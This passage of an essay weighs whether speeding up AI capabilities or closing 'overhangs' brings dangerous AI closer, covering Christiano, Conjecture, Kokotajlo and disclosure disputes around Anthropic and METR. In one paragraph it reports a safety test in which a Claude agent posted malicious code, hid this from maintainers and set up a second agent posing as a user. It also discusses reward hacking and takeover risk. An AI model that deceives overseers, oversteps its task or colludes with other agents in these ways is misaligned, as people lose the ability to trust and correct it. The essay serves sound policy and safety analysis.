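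He made a similar argument about GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded GPT-4. If someone had built it in 2010, he wrote, the world might have reached 2023's AI capabilities by about 2018, and people would have had more time to respond to the risks. GPT-3 would have arrived ten years early but the later systems only five years early, so the world would have regained half of the lost time, which matches his guess of 0.5 for *r*.

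Christiano didn't think this was still true in 2023. He thought faster progress had gone from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. By then, society was putting much more effort into understanding and adapting to AI, so losing time did more harm. AI was also set to grow through five more orders of magnitude "distressingly quickly", with less to slow it down naturally. He admitted he might change his mind in hindsight if really good safety work turned out to begin only once researchers had dangerous enough systems to study. But he also wrote that if catastrophically risky AI was very near, progress in 2023 could be doing significant net harm.

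The critics he was debating put the switch a little earlier, at GPT-2, and noted that this left little disagreement about whether to speed up. They objected mainly to his assumption that the investment was coming anyway. They thought the field had settled on huge general-purpose language models partly by accident, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scaling. Without those models, researchers might have kept working on smaller, specialised systems that were easier to make safe. If so, early success helped determine which field grew, in addition to using up easy gains.

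Christiano also declined to recommend acceleration even where his argument was strongest. He guessed that better agents were good on balance, but said he would hesitate to speed them up deliberately to improve safety, and he strongly discouraged others from trying. Companies were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher who joined in would change very little. He wanted people to stop treating some extra speed as a decisive objection to work with other benefits. This is much weaker than Altman's claim that the safest future includes an early arrival.

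Christiano wrote that if the overhang was so severe that existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, the overwhelming priority would be to notice this and hold back progress beyond GPT-4. People could then get the benefits from fairly safe models without building much stronger ones by mistake. Developers would make the neglected improvements to agent software while restraining the growth of the models it runs on. His argument gives much less support to making those improvements without that restraint.

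### Agents after the money arrived

Language model agents are no longer neglected, and OpenAI relies heavily on them in its own research. Developers have also gone beyond building programs around finished models and now train agents with reinforcement learning to maximize reward, according to Christiano (2026) in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*.

By his rule, *r* for agents should therefore have fallen. It is hard to tell how far, because the rule compares fields with each other. If chips are still the slowest part of AI progress, agent software might still have a clawback above zero. But the rush of investment that early work was supposed to forestall has already happened. Publishing a better agent design today gives it to well-funded teams that can build on it immediately. These teams may all have missed some easy improvements, but with so many people looking, someone will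 probably find them soon.

The growing use of agents in AI research is a bigger problem for the clawback. In his statement, Christiano warned that fully automating this research could set off a loop of AI improving AI. He called the evidence very uncertain but thought the loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. His 2023 argument relied on those two limits to return the lost time. If the loop overcomes them, an improvement to agents brings powerful AI closer without slowing later progress, and *r* is zero or less.

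He also estimated that the loop could produce more algorithmic progress within six months of full automation than there has been in all the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. That would be at least eighteen times the average pace of those years. An improvement that once took a year would take about three weeks, so making it in advance would save about three weeks at the critical time. To make up for a year lost now, those weeks would have to be worth around eighteen times as much as ordinary ones.

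Christiano also welcomed agents in 2023 for a reason unrelated to overhangs. The agents he described worked in steps that people could read, and a person would probably approve of each step. He thought they might become about as useful as humans before they showed any serious reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. One reader objected that companies would soon train agents on whole tasks, which would make them harder to check and to align. Christiano expected such training to make at most a marginal difference to their performance.

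So far the reader's forecast looks better, as the success of OpenAI's o1 suggests. But Christiano was right that models would gain more and more from reasoning in writing before they answered, a related prediction he had offered to bet on.

He now cites agents as evidence of danger. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example from one of his lectures, about a safety test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete its task. When the code's maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done and set up a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

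### Christiano's position in late 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In his statement at the time, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that developers should slow down as necessary and share evidence about the risks openly. In it, he didn't mention overhangs or the idea that a slowdown might leave less time later.

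By November he sounded more alarmed. He opened that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). That estimate assumes nobody slows down, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15% he gave in September. He also saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

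His estimate for the coming year did rise. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the following week, Patel (2026) quotes him as saying the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if developers didn't slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano changed his view partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

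In the same interview, Christiano said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep them secret. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company later saw its models becoming dangerous and slowed down, someone who had stolen its methods could continue at full speed. Constantin reports that Christiano expected better security to take at least some months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share his view.

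Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the proposed pause as lasting until both security and alignment are ready, while Patel mentions only securing the models and research secrets. The difference matters because a company can plan a year of security work, but nobody knows how long alignment will take.

The clawback formula counts the days that come back later but assumes that somebody can use them. As the theft argument shows, a careful developer can't control how fast others apply a leaked method, so the returned time may be lost to a race. Publishing a method has the same effect as a leak, except that everybody gets it at once.

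Christiano's advice has changed a lot since 2023, but it is consistent with what he wrote then. He had already said that faster progress could do serious harm if dangerous AI was very near, and he now thinks it may be. The formula supports the same conclusion. The number *v* compares later days with present ones, and if superintelligence may be a year away, present days are already late ones. If *v* falls to 1, speeding up does harm for any *r* below 1.

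The same formula applies in reverse to a pause. Suppose developers stop improving algorithms for twelve months and, when they resume, catch up on half of what they missed. Powerful AI then arrives six months later than it would have. With *v* at 2, the world gains twelve months and loses six that are worth twice as much, so the pause has no net benefit. With *v* at 1, the net gain is six months. The catch-up could be larger than half, because a compute overhang would build up during the pause. Even then, the pause could still be worthwhile if companies used it to secure their methods and could afterwards slow down without a thief overtaking them.

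## The case for publishing what models can do but not how they are built

Christiano now wants AI companies to keep their algorithms secret, but in 2023 he argued that people should share much more about what AI systems can and can't do. These positions are consistent if unexpected capabilities are more dangerous than fast progress. Governments, the public and developers can prepare only if they know what models can do, while knowing how to build models mostly helps people build more of them.

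The case for publishing what models can do holds even if there is no overhang. A published test score doesn't reveal the technique behind it, so it does little to reduce an insight overhang. A jump in capability may still come, but fewer people will be caught unprepared.

### Why Christiano put understanding ahead of speed

Christiano wrote his 2023 post at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tested whether AI models could do dangerous things. The group has since become METR, an independent nonprofit whose stated mission is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. In the summer of 2023, it described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. Christiano thought it should eventually publish much more of this material.

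He argued that developers who underestimate their models won't spend enough on precautions. How much security a lab needs, for example, depends on how much harm a stolen model could do. Even a careful developer can go wrong by assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use, or can't find a way around human control. He also argued that governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do, and that clear evidence makes a reckless policy harder to defend. He expected this to matter most over the following few years, when he thought most of the risk would come from people being taken by surprise.

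Christiano estimated that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities does 5 to 10 times as much good as the resulting acceleration does harm. For instance, if better understanding cut the risk by 20%, the acceleration would add back only 2 to 4%.

He thought the harm was this small partly because the people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little. They also knew the models well from daily use, so published evidence would mostly inform people outside the field. Progress also depends on so many things that no single influence can account for much of it.

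Christiano's estimate of the harm also assumed that some of the lost time would be regained later. A reader replied that nobody needs to accept that assumption. This reader was much less sure that speeding up agents was harmless, but agreed that understanding capabilities was valuable, and thought that was enough to justify publishing many test results, with care not to leak technical secrets. Christiano agreed that either reason was sufficient and said he should probably have put the argument about understanding first. By his numbers, dropping the assumption about regaining time would have to make the harm at least five times as large to cancel the benefit.

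Christiano's numbers are guesses, and he offered no measurements to support them. His claim that insiders already know what models can do also depends on which insiders he means. OpenAI's researchers knew that reasoning models would scale more than a year before the company announced o1. Its rivals didn't have those results, even if they knew the publicly available models well. Competitors can learn more from an honest account of a company's internal models when those models are further ahead of its public ones.

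### Kokotajlo's case against building AGI in secret

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, predicted that the first company to build AGI would hide it for some months while using it to automate research and build stronger systems. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected this delay to grow because company leaders would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down.

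A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought they would most likely end up with AI far beyond human ability and wrongly believe it was aligned. If it was aligned, they could use it to seize power, and he thought even the well-meaning ones would be tempted.

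Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he expected it to intensify the race. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He proposed that once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, the company should post its best internal results on a public leaderboard and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. It should also publish a safety case, meaning its full argument for why its work isn't endangering people, and let employees criticise that argument in public without asking permission. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would stay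 private so that terrorists couldn't run the model themselves.

Kokotajlo accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he expected 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking the safety case and studying the models. He was more confident that secrecy was dangerous than he was in any of these measures.

One reader objected that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal scores, access to models and employees' accounts could together reveal a lot. They would point rivals towards the right research, help them raise money, and let them train their own models on the stronger model's answers (distillation).

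Another reader answered that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is going on already, while everyone else lacks a credible source and can dismiss the news as hype. This reader also doubted that a company with a bigger lead would use more of that lead to work on safety. The objector had some sympathy with that, but worried that if the companies that guard their secrets best also take the most care over safety, forcing everybody to be open would mostly help the careless ones. The objector also estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would, on balance, reduce spending on safety.

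Kokotajlo's historical example shows that a determined state can steal secrets, but he also needs to show that commercial rivals already have them. The intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic that Christiano described in November 2026 suggest that secrets are poorly protected against thieves in general, but a law-abiding competitor would still gain from publication.

### How much a rival learns from a result

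A developer can disclose its work in stages, and each stage is useful to both the public and its competitors.

| What the developer releases | What the public learns | What a competitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | How well the model does on one kind of task, if people trust the test | That the result is possible, and which skills improved |
| Demonstration | What the model can do, in a form that non-experts can judge | Which uses are worth building, with hints from the model's speed and mistakes |
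| Named approach | Roughly why the model improved, and whether to expect more | Which line of research to fund and which to drop |
| Full method | Enough for outside experts to check the claims and look for flaws | How to build the system, given enough chips and engineers |
| Model weights | Whatever researchers can find by studying and testing the model itself | A working copy to run, alter or distil, though not necessarily the method behind it |

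Disclosing a capability becomes disclosing a method at roughly the point where a lab names its approach. The two are hard to separate because knowing that something works is often much of the insight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has ten promising directions, only one of which will work, and that each takes three months to try. Trying them one at a time, the lab will need 16.5 months on average to find the right one. If a rival announces which direction worked, the lab will need only three months, about four-fifths less time.

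The announcement saves a smaller share of the total time when most of the work comes after finding the right direction. If turning that direction into a finished system takes another two years, the announcement cuts the total from 40.5 months to 27, or by a third. A vague result therefore matters less for a technique that takes years of engineering than for a simple trick that nobody had thought worth trying. Simple tricks are also the most likely to cause a sudden jump, so they most need a warning, even though a warning is most likely to give them away.

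OpenAI's announcement of o1 covered the first three rows of the table. Its charts were more useful to the public than any single score because they suggested that further gains were coming. But the charts also gave competitors a strong reason to invest, and OpenAI could not have warned the public about those gains without also informing its rivals.

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues review how fields such as biology and nuclear technology handle dangerous information. They argue that the release of GPT-3 probably helped similar models spread by creating publicity, revealing something about the algorithms and encouraging people to build open-source tools, but that the release of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made people more aware of risks and safety problems.

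They also point out that a lab can publish a secret later but can't take it back once published, so a lab that is deeply uncertain has a reason to wait. This is a good argument for keeping methods private, but a weaker one for withholding warnings, which lose their value if they come too late. Christiano similarly wrote that neither sharing nor withholding was a safe default, because trying to limit public understanding could itself end in catastrophe.

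Evidence of capability is also only useful if it comes with some description of the method. An agent's score depends on the tools it had, how many attempts it got and how its makers organised its work. A reader who doesn't know these things can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a clumsy setup. Christiano therefore wanted people to share details of agent design along with the results, even where the design slightly improved on what others were using.

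### Anthropic's version of the policy

Anthropic has come closest to adopting this position as company policy, although it began with more secrecy than the position requires. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it wrote that it generally doesn't publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful even about demonstrating what its best systems could do. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, and began releasing it only when public systems had nearly caught up.

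That decision avoided adding to the race for a while, but it also kept evidence of capability from the public. Most people first encountered a chatbot of this kind when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic didn't mean to stay quiet in every case, and wrote in the same document that if AI safety turned out to be close to impossible, its job would be to gather as much evidence of this as possible and sound the alarm.

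Anthropic seems to have planned to stay slightly behind the frontier. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities so that its safety research would be relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. A company at the front can no longer wait to learn what is possible from other companies' products.

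Anthropic still keeps its methods private, but it now regularly publishes reports on what its models can do and the risks they pose. Version 3 of its safety policy requires a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 with one appendix redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey.

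Anthropic's handling of Mythos, its new tier of models in 2026, shows how restricted release works in practice. The public learned of the first Mythos model in March through an accidental data leak. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released, and that only early-access customers could use it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Access to Claude Mythos Preview remained restricted, and in June Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 as a model of the same class made safe for general use.

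Restricting access in this way limits misuse and gives the developer time to add safeguards. But until the leak, people outside a small circle didn't know there was anything to prepare for. Kokotajlo worried about this kind of gap, and Anthropic could have closed it by publishing test results while still restricting access to the model.

Another difficulty is that a model that is good at AI research can speed up anyone who uses it, even if its maker never reveals a method. Anthropic at first secretly limited how much Fable 5 would help with such research, but backed away from the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

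*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* complains that users couldn't tell whether the model was performing at its best or below its ability, and predicts that many researchers will never trust it again. Hidden limits also make test results ambiguous, because outsiders who see a model do badly at research can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its maker has restricted it. An open refusal would protect the company's lead about as well without misleading anybody.

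### METR's redacted assessment

The policy's hardest test so far came when outsiders wanted evidence about Anthropic's own research. From August to October 2026, METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

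Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

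The evidence METR said it couldn't discuss included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's worry about this material is plausible, because a competitor that learned which obstacles were holding Anthropic back, and which had just disappeared, would know where to put its own researchers.

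A tester can demonstrate that a model writes malicious code without explaining how anyone trained it. But most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is about how developers build models. Publishing capabilities but not methods therefore works worst for this risk, which is the one Kokotajlo and Christiano now worry about most.

The published part still gave the public an outside estimate of the acceleration, with a range, from people who had seen the data, though readers had to trust METR's judgment. Rivals learned little from it except that AI assistance was helping, which most developers could see in their own work.

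METR also found a case where Anthropic had left out something that would hardly have helped a competitor. Anthropic's public risk report that August described the boost from AI to its research as substantial but short of a doubling. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate of a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

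In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Disclosing this uncertainty doesn't reveal any techniques, so a policy of publishing capabilities but not methods can't justify hiding it.

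Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by arguing that the information had commercial value and that competitors could use it to speed up their own work. Both reasons lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered. The concern about speeding up competitors is at least consistent with what the company wrote in 2023, when it had much less to lose commercially.

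A company can also show sensitive evidence to people who don't build AI. METR's access was an example, although Anthropic decided what METR could publish and dropped a planned check of how the company divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Companies can also easily refuse such access. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

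The House of Commons committee responsible for business and science asked for the unredacted METR report in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, again because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up others' work. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White accepted that withholding the material made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company would keep assessing.

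The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked to see it in confidence by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

Byrne's request is hard to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave. A parliamentary committee doesn't train models, so the report could speed up other developers only if somebody leaked it. That risk grows with every reader, but Anthropic had already accepted it when it gave METR access. Confidential access would let elected politicians and their advisers check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. The wider public would still depend on what those readers chose to say, so it wouldn't gain the understanding that Christiano hoped for.

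## The case that closing an overhang is itself acceleration

Some critics of the overhang argument think that getting more out of existing models brings dangerous AI closer, whatever the developer publishes afterwards. Their objection applies even to a developer that publishes its test results and keeps its methods secret, because it has still built the system it tested.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) makes this case directly. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published it in the same month as Altman's statement. It responds to Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF and to a remark by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Shah had written that slowing AI down could make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over, because computing power and more efficient algorithms would have accumulated in the meantime.

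### Conjecture's argument

Conjecture saw no clear distinction between eliminating an overhang and discovering a new capability. When researchers found that models solve more problems if they reason in writing first, they eliminated an overhang, but they also made AI better at solving problems. Labs could then train later models to reason this way from the start.

A discovery also attracts money and talent. It makes models more impressive to outsiders and more useful to customers, so investors fund further progress. Conjecture worried that this investment would compound.

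Conjecture also argued that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models. A technique that does no harm in GPT-3 might be dangerous in GPT-4, and GPT-5 might be safe by itself but not when combined with several new techniques. Conjecture compared each advance to rolling a die that becomes more heavily weighted against humanity as capabilities improve.

Finally, small advances could add up to a large acceleration if every safety researcher reasons that their own discovery hardly matters because someone else would soon have made it. Any group can also go ahead without the others' consent, so Conjecture expected more of this work than would be ideal.

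Conjecture concluded that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should presume that speeding up public progress is wrong. It allowed exceptions only if the case for them was overwhelming, partly because arguments for moving faster already bring money and prestige.

Shah agreed that closing an overhang means discovering capabilities, but didn't see how this refuted Christiano, who had said the same thing. Christiano claimed that such discoveries also help by leaving less room for a sudden jump later.

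Shah is right that one act can both close an overhang and accelerate AI progress. But Conjecture's point makes the benefit harder to count on. A researcher can't tell whether others would have found the technique at a bad time or not until much later, and the work is the same in either case.

The die comparison supports both sides. In the two-date example, the late discovery causes a much larger jump than the early one, so waiting makes the roll more dangerous. Waiting is still better if people use the extra years to learn how to make strong systems safe, or if the late discovery would never have happened.

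### What one doubling does to a growth curve

Conjecture illustrated its argument with a chart in which AI capability grows exponentially and a small early increase produces a second curve that reaches "lethal" AGI much sooner. On an exponential curve, the time lost to an early increase stays the same as capability grows, but the chart makes it look as if the loss keeps growing.

Suppose AI capability starts at 1, doubles every 12 months, and becomes dangerous at 64. Without any special discovery, it reaches 64 in month 72. If a discovery doubles capability at the start, it reaches 64 in month 60. It also reaches every earlier and later level 12 months sooner.

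The lead in time is always one doubling time, even though the gap in capability keeps growing, from 4 versus 2 in month 12 to 64 versus 32 in month 60. Making the same discovery in month 50 would also bring the dangerous level forward to month 60, so on this curve an early push brings that level forward no more than a late one.

In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Shah pointed out that the "small" increase in the chart equalled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He thought an effect of that size would require something like a method for getting GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's computing power. Another reader noted that a jump that brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15 must amount to five years of progress.

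Conjecture replied that the chart was only a quick illustration of compounding, and that people often can't tell at the time how much a small action will matter. Its example was a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year.

Suppose the field was already spending $10 billion a year and received an extra $2 billion. If spending grew by 20% a year either way, it would reach about $74 billion after ten years instead of $62 billion. The field would have added that much in the first year anyway, so the extra money keeps spending one year ahead throughout.

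If the extra $2 billion arrived ten years later, it would put spending only about two months ahead. Conjecture is therefore right that a discovery matters more when it comes early, if it attracts the same sum whenever it comes. Shah asked why the discovery would have the same value at both times. A much larger field would probably invest more in it. If the discovery raised spending by 20% whenever it came, it would always put spending one year ahead.

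Shah's alternative was to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. That duration is the time lost, and if progress is exponential, compounding does not increase it.

The loss then depends on how fast the field is moving. Shah used to think that the computing power needed to match an existing result fell about threefold a year, but later raised his estimate to between tenfold and thirtyfold. If all progress happened at these rates, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would save seven to eight months on his old estimate and about two to four months on the new one. These savings are probably underestimates for discoveries at the frontier, because matching an existing result is easier than producing a new one.

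### When an early push costs more

A commenter who had joined OpenAI agreed that Conjecture's claim fails for exponential growth, but thought it might hold under something like hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. AI research could grow this way if AI does a growing share of the work. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how early coding tools speed up the research a little, later systems speed it up more, and an AGI could by definition do all of it.

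Suppose six doublings still take 72 months in total, but the first takes 24 months and the next five take 18, 12, 9, 6 and 3. A discovery that replaces the first doubling brings dangerous AI 24 months closer, while one that replaces the last brings it only 3 months closer. On this curve, Conjecture is right that early pushes shorten the timeline more than late ones.

After the discovery, however, the lead stays at 24 months, the time the field would have taken to make that doubling. Later progress doesn't offset any of this lead, because the last three doublings take 18 months with or without the discovery. In Christiano's terms, the clawback *r* is zero.

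The loss grows only if the discovery also makes later progress faster than the field's normal speed at that level of capability. The next table returns to a baseline of 12-month doublings and shows when AI reaches each level. In the last three columns, a discovery supplies the first doubling in month 0. Later doublings take 12 months as before, 10 months because the discovery attracted extra money, or 14 months because it used up easy improvements.

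| Doublings reached | No early discovery | Discovery, same pace afterwards | Discovery attracts extra money | Discovery uses up easy improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 12 | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| 2 | Month 24 | Month 12 | Month 10 | Month 14 |
| 4 | Month 48 | Month 36 | Month 30 | Month 42 |
| 6 | Month 72 | Month 60 | Month 50 | Month 70 |

If the discovery attracts extra money, the initial lead of 12 months grows to 22, and *r* is about −0.8. If it uses up easy improvements, the lead shrinks to 2 months, and *r* is about 0.8. Conjecture's argument depends on the first effect being stronger, and Christiano's depends on the second being stronger. Both effects could also occur at once and cancel out.

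Success attracting investors supports Conjecture's argument only if a discovery brings in money that the same level of capability wouldn't otherwise have attracted, for instance by persuading investors to back a whole line of research. If investors simply invest more as AI improves, a discovery that puts AI a year ahead puts investment at most a year ahead too, so the lead doesn't grow.

Conjecture thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had done this. That is plausible for a result that changes what the whole field works on, but much less plausible for a minor improvement to a method that companies already fund.

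The preliminary data that an AI Impacts researcher described to Christiano fit the case where the pace stays the same, so they don't support either side.

### When closing an overhang would clearly be good

The commenter who had joined OpenAI also said that closing an overhang would be obviously good if three conditions held. First, it must be extremely likely that someone would close it eventually. Second, closing it early must have no further effect on capabilities, so nobody spends more because of impressive demonstrations or gets additional ideas from having longer to work with the better systems. Third, the overhang must not be the only remaining obstacle to AGI.

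The commenter imagined an ideal case in which AGI was certain to arrive in X years. Pressing a button would instantly complete half of the remaining research, and then all progress would stop for X/2 years before continuing exactly as it would have. If X is 10, people get the AI of year 5 today and have five years to study it, and AGI still arrives in year 10. The pause restores all of the lost time, so *r* is 1.

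At the other extreme, the overhang is the only thing preventing AGI. Closing it then brings AGI immediately, leaving no later period in which to regain the lost time.

Real cases fall in between, and early closure can be worthwhile on average without meeting the commenter's conditions. Suppose that time later is worth twice as much as time now (*v* = 2), and that *r* is 1 if others would have found the technique at a bad time and 0 if they wouldn't have found it at all. Early closure then breaks even if there is a 50% chance that others would have found it. If early closure also attracts enough investment to make *r* −0.5 when others wouldn't have found the technique, the required chance rises to two-thirds.

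Closing an overhang early is riskier if the technique might be the last missing piece. Suppose that closing an overhang usually brings a net benefit worth three months of preparation, but that closing the last one loses five years. Early closure then does harm on average if the chance that this overhang is the last is above about 5%. If someone else would have found the missing piece within a year anyway, early closure loses at most one year, and the chance would have to be above 20%.

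This supports Conjecture's caution about unknown combinations of models and techniques, at least when AI may already be close to a dangerous level. The risk matters much less when all existing systems are clearly far from that level.

The condition that closing an overhang must not attract investment is especially hard to meet. *Against argument from overhang risk*, a forum post about what would happen after a pause, argues that the inputs to AI progress, including chip supply, seem to depend on demand from AI labs, and so questions whether hardware would keep piling up during a pause. But if chipmakers respond to demand, a successful new technique should also lead them to make more chips.

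A participant in the discussion thought that a hardware shortage during the AI boom showed that chipmakers were cautious. If so, they might take years to respond to extra demand by making many more chips, and some of the time lost to an early discovery could be regained in the meantime.

A more basic problem is that an overhang may not stay closed. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power to run. Such an AI might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that allow a thousand smarter-than-human AIs to run, each thinking thousands of times faster than people.

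The supplement argues that there is plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city while a human body runs on about as much as a large light bulb. Using up the available hardware would therefore leave an enormous insight overhang. An AI that already occupies most of the world's computers might progress slowly at first because it would have little computing power to spare for research. But people couldn't rely on that shortage, because the AI's own discoveries could end it.

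### Estimates or a presumption

Shah objected to using a presumption in place of an argument. He said nobody in the debate thought advancing capabilities was good in every way. He agreed that losing time for alignment research was bad, but thought critics should weigh this against the benefit of smaller overhangs. He found it strange to rule out an action because it had some bad effects, however many good ones it had.

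The commenter who had joined OpenAI then retreated to a weaker claim, that closing an overhang usually loses much more time than it gains. Shah asked for reasons to believe this, and said he disliked talk of burdens of proof. The commenter pointed mainly to the incentives to work on capabilities, which may be a reason to distrust people's estimates but isn't evidence of how much time is lost or gained.

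Christiano also asked for numbers and offered a rough calculation of his own. It covers safety research that makes AI more capable as a side effect, and it multiplies three guesses:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1% to 10%.
- *B* is how much a safety researcher who ignores side effects speeds up AI, compared with someone working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
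- *C* is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

*A* × *B* × *C* gives a harm of 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. After further corrections, Christiano estimated about 1%. One correction was that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer; the rest comes from things such as more computing power and experience with products.

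This also answers Conjecture's worry that small advances add up, because *A* covers all safety researchers together. On Christiano's figures, their combined side effects equal 0.1% to 1% of the field's research effort. If progress is proportional to effort, these side effects bring AI at most about four days closer per year of work.

The result depends heavily on *B*. Christiano thought many people in AI safety would put it near 100%, and near 1,000% for work they considered good alignment research. At 100%, the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit, which he agreed would be worth thinking about. At 1,000%, the harm equals or exceeds the benefit. He also warned that avoiding side effects hurts safety work. If safety researchers avoided 30% of possible topics, he guessed the loss would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30% less safety work, because they would crowd into the remaining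 topics.

Conjecture replied that its main concern was deliberate acceleration, which Christiano's calculation does little to defend. Someone who sets out to close an overhang is working on capabilities directly, so *B* is 100% by definition. There may also be no safety research to offset the harm, in which case any benefit has to come from slower or less abrupt progress later. Christiano thought Conjecture had overstated its case here too, but his own estimates of *r* and *v* left him unsure whether faster progress on agents did good or harm.

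Shah and Christiano are right that a presumption can't show how large an effect is. But when plausible estimates range from a large loss to a large gain, people still need a rule for deciding what to do. Conjecture's rule is reasonable for deliberate acceleration because a researcher who waits can still go ahead later, but acceleration, like publishing a secret, can't be undone. The rule is much less convincing for safety research with minor side effects, where waiting has a clear downside and the likely acceleration is small.

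### Withholding ideas in 2026

Conjecture had an "infohazard policy" to limit how much its safety research advanced capabilities. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment in 2026 had a similar aim. But Anthropic continued the research, so its secrecy did not reduce the acceleration inside the company.

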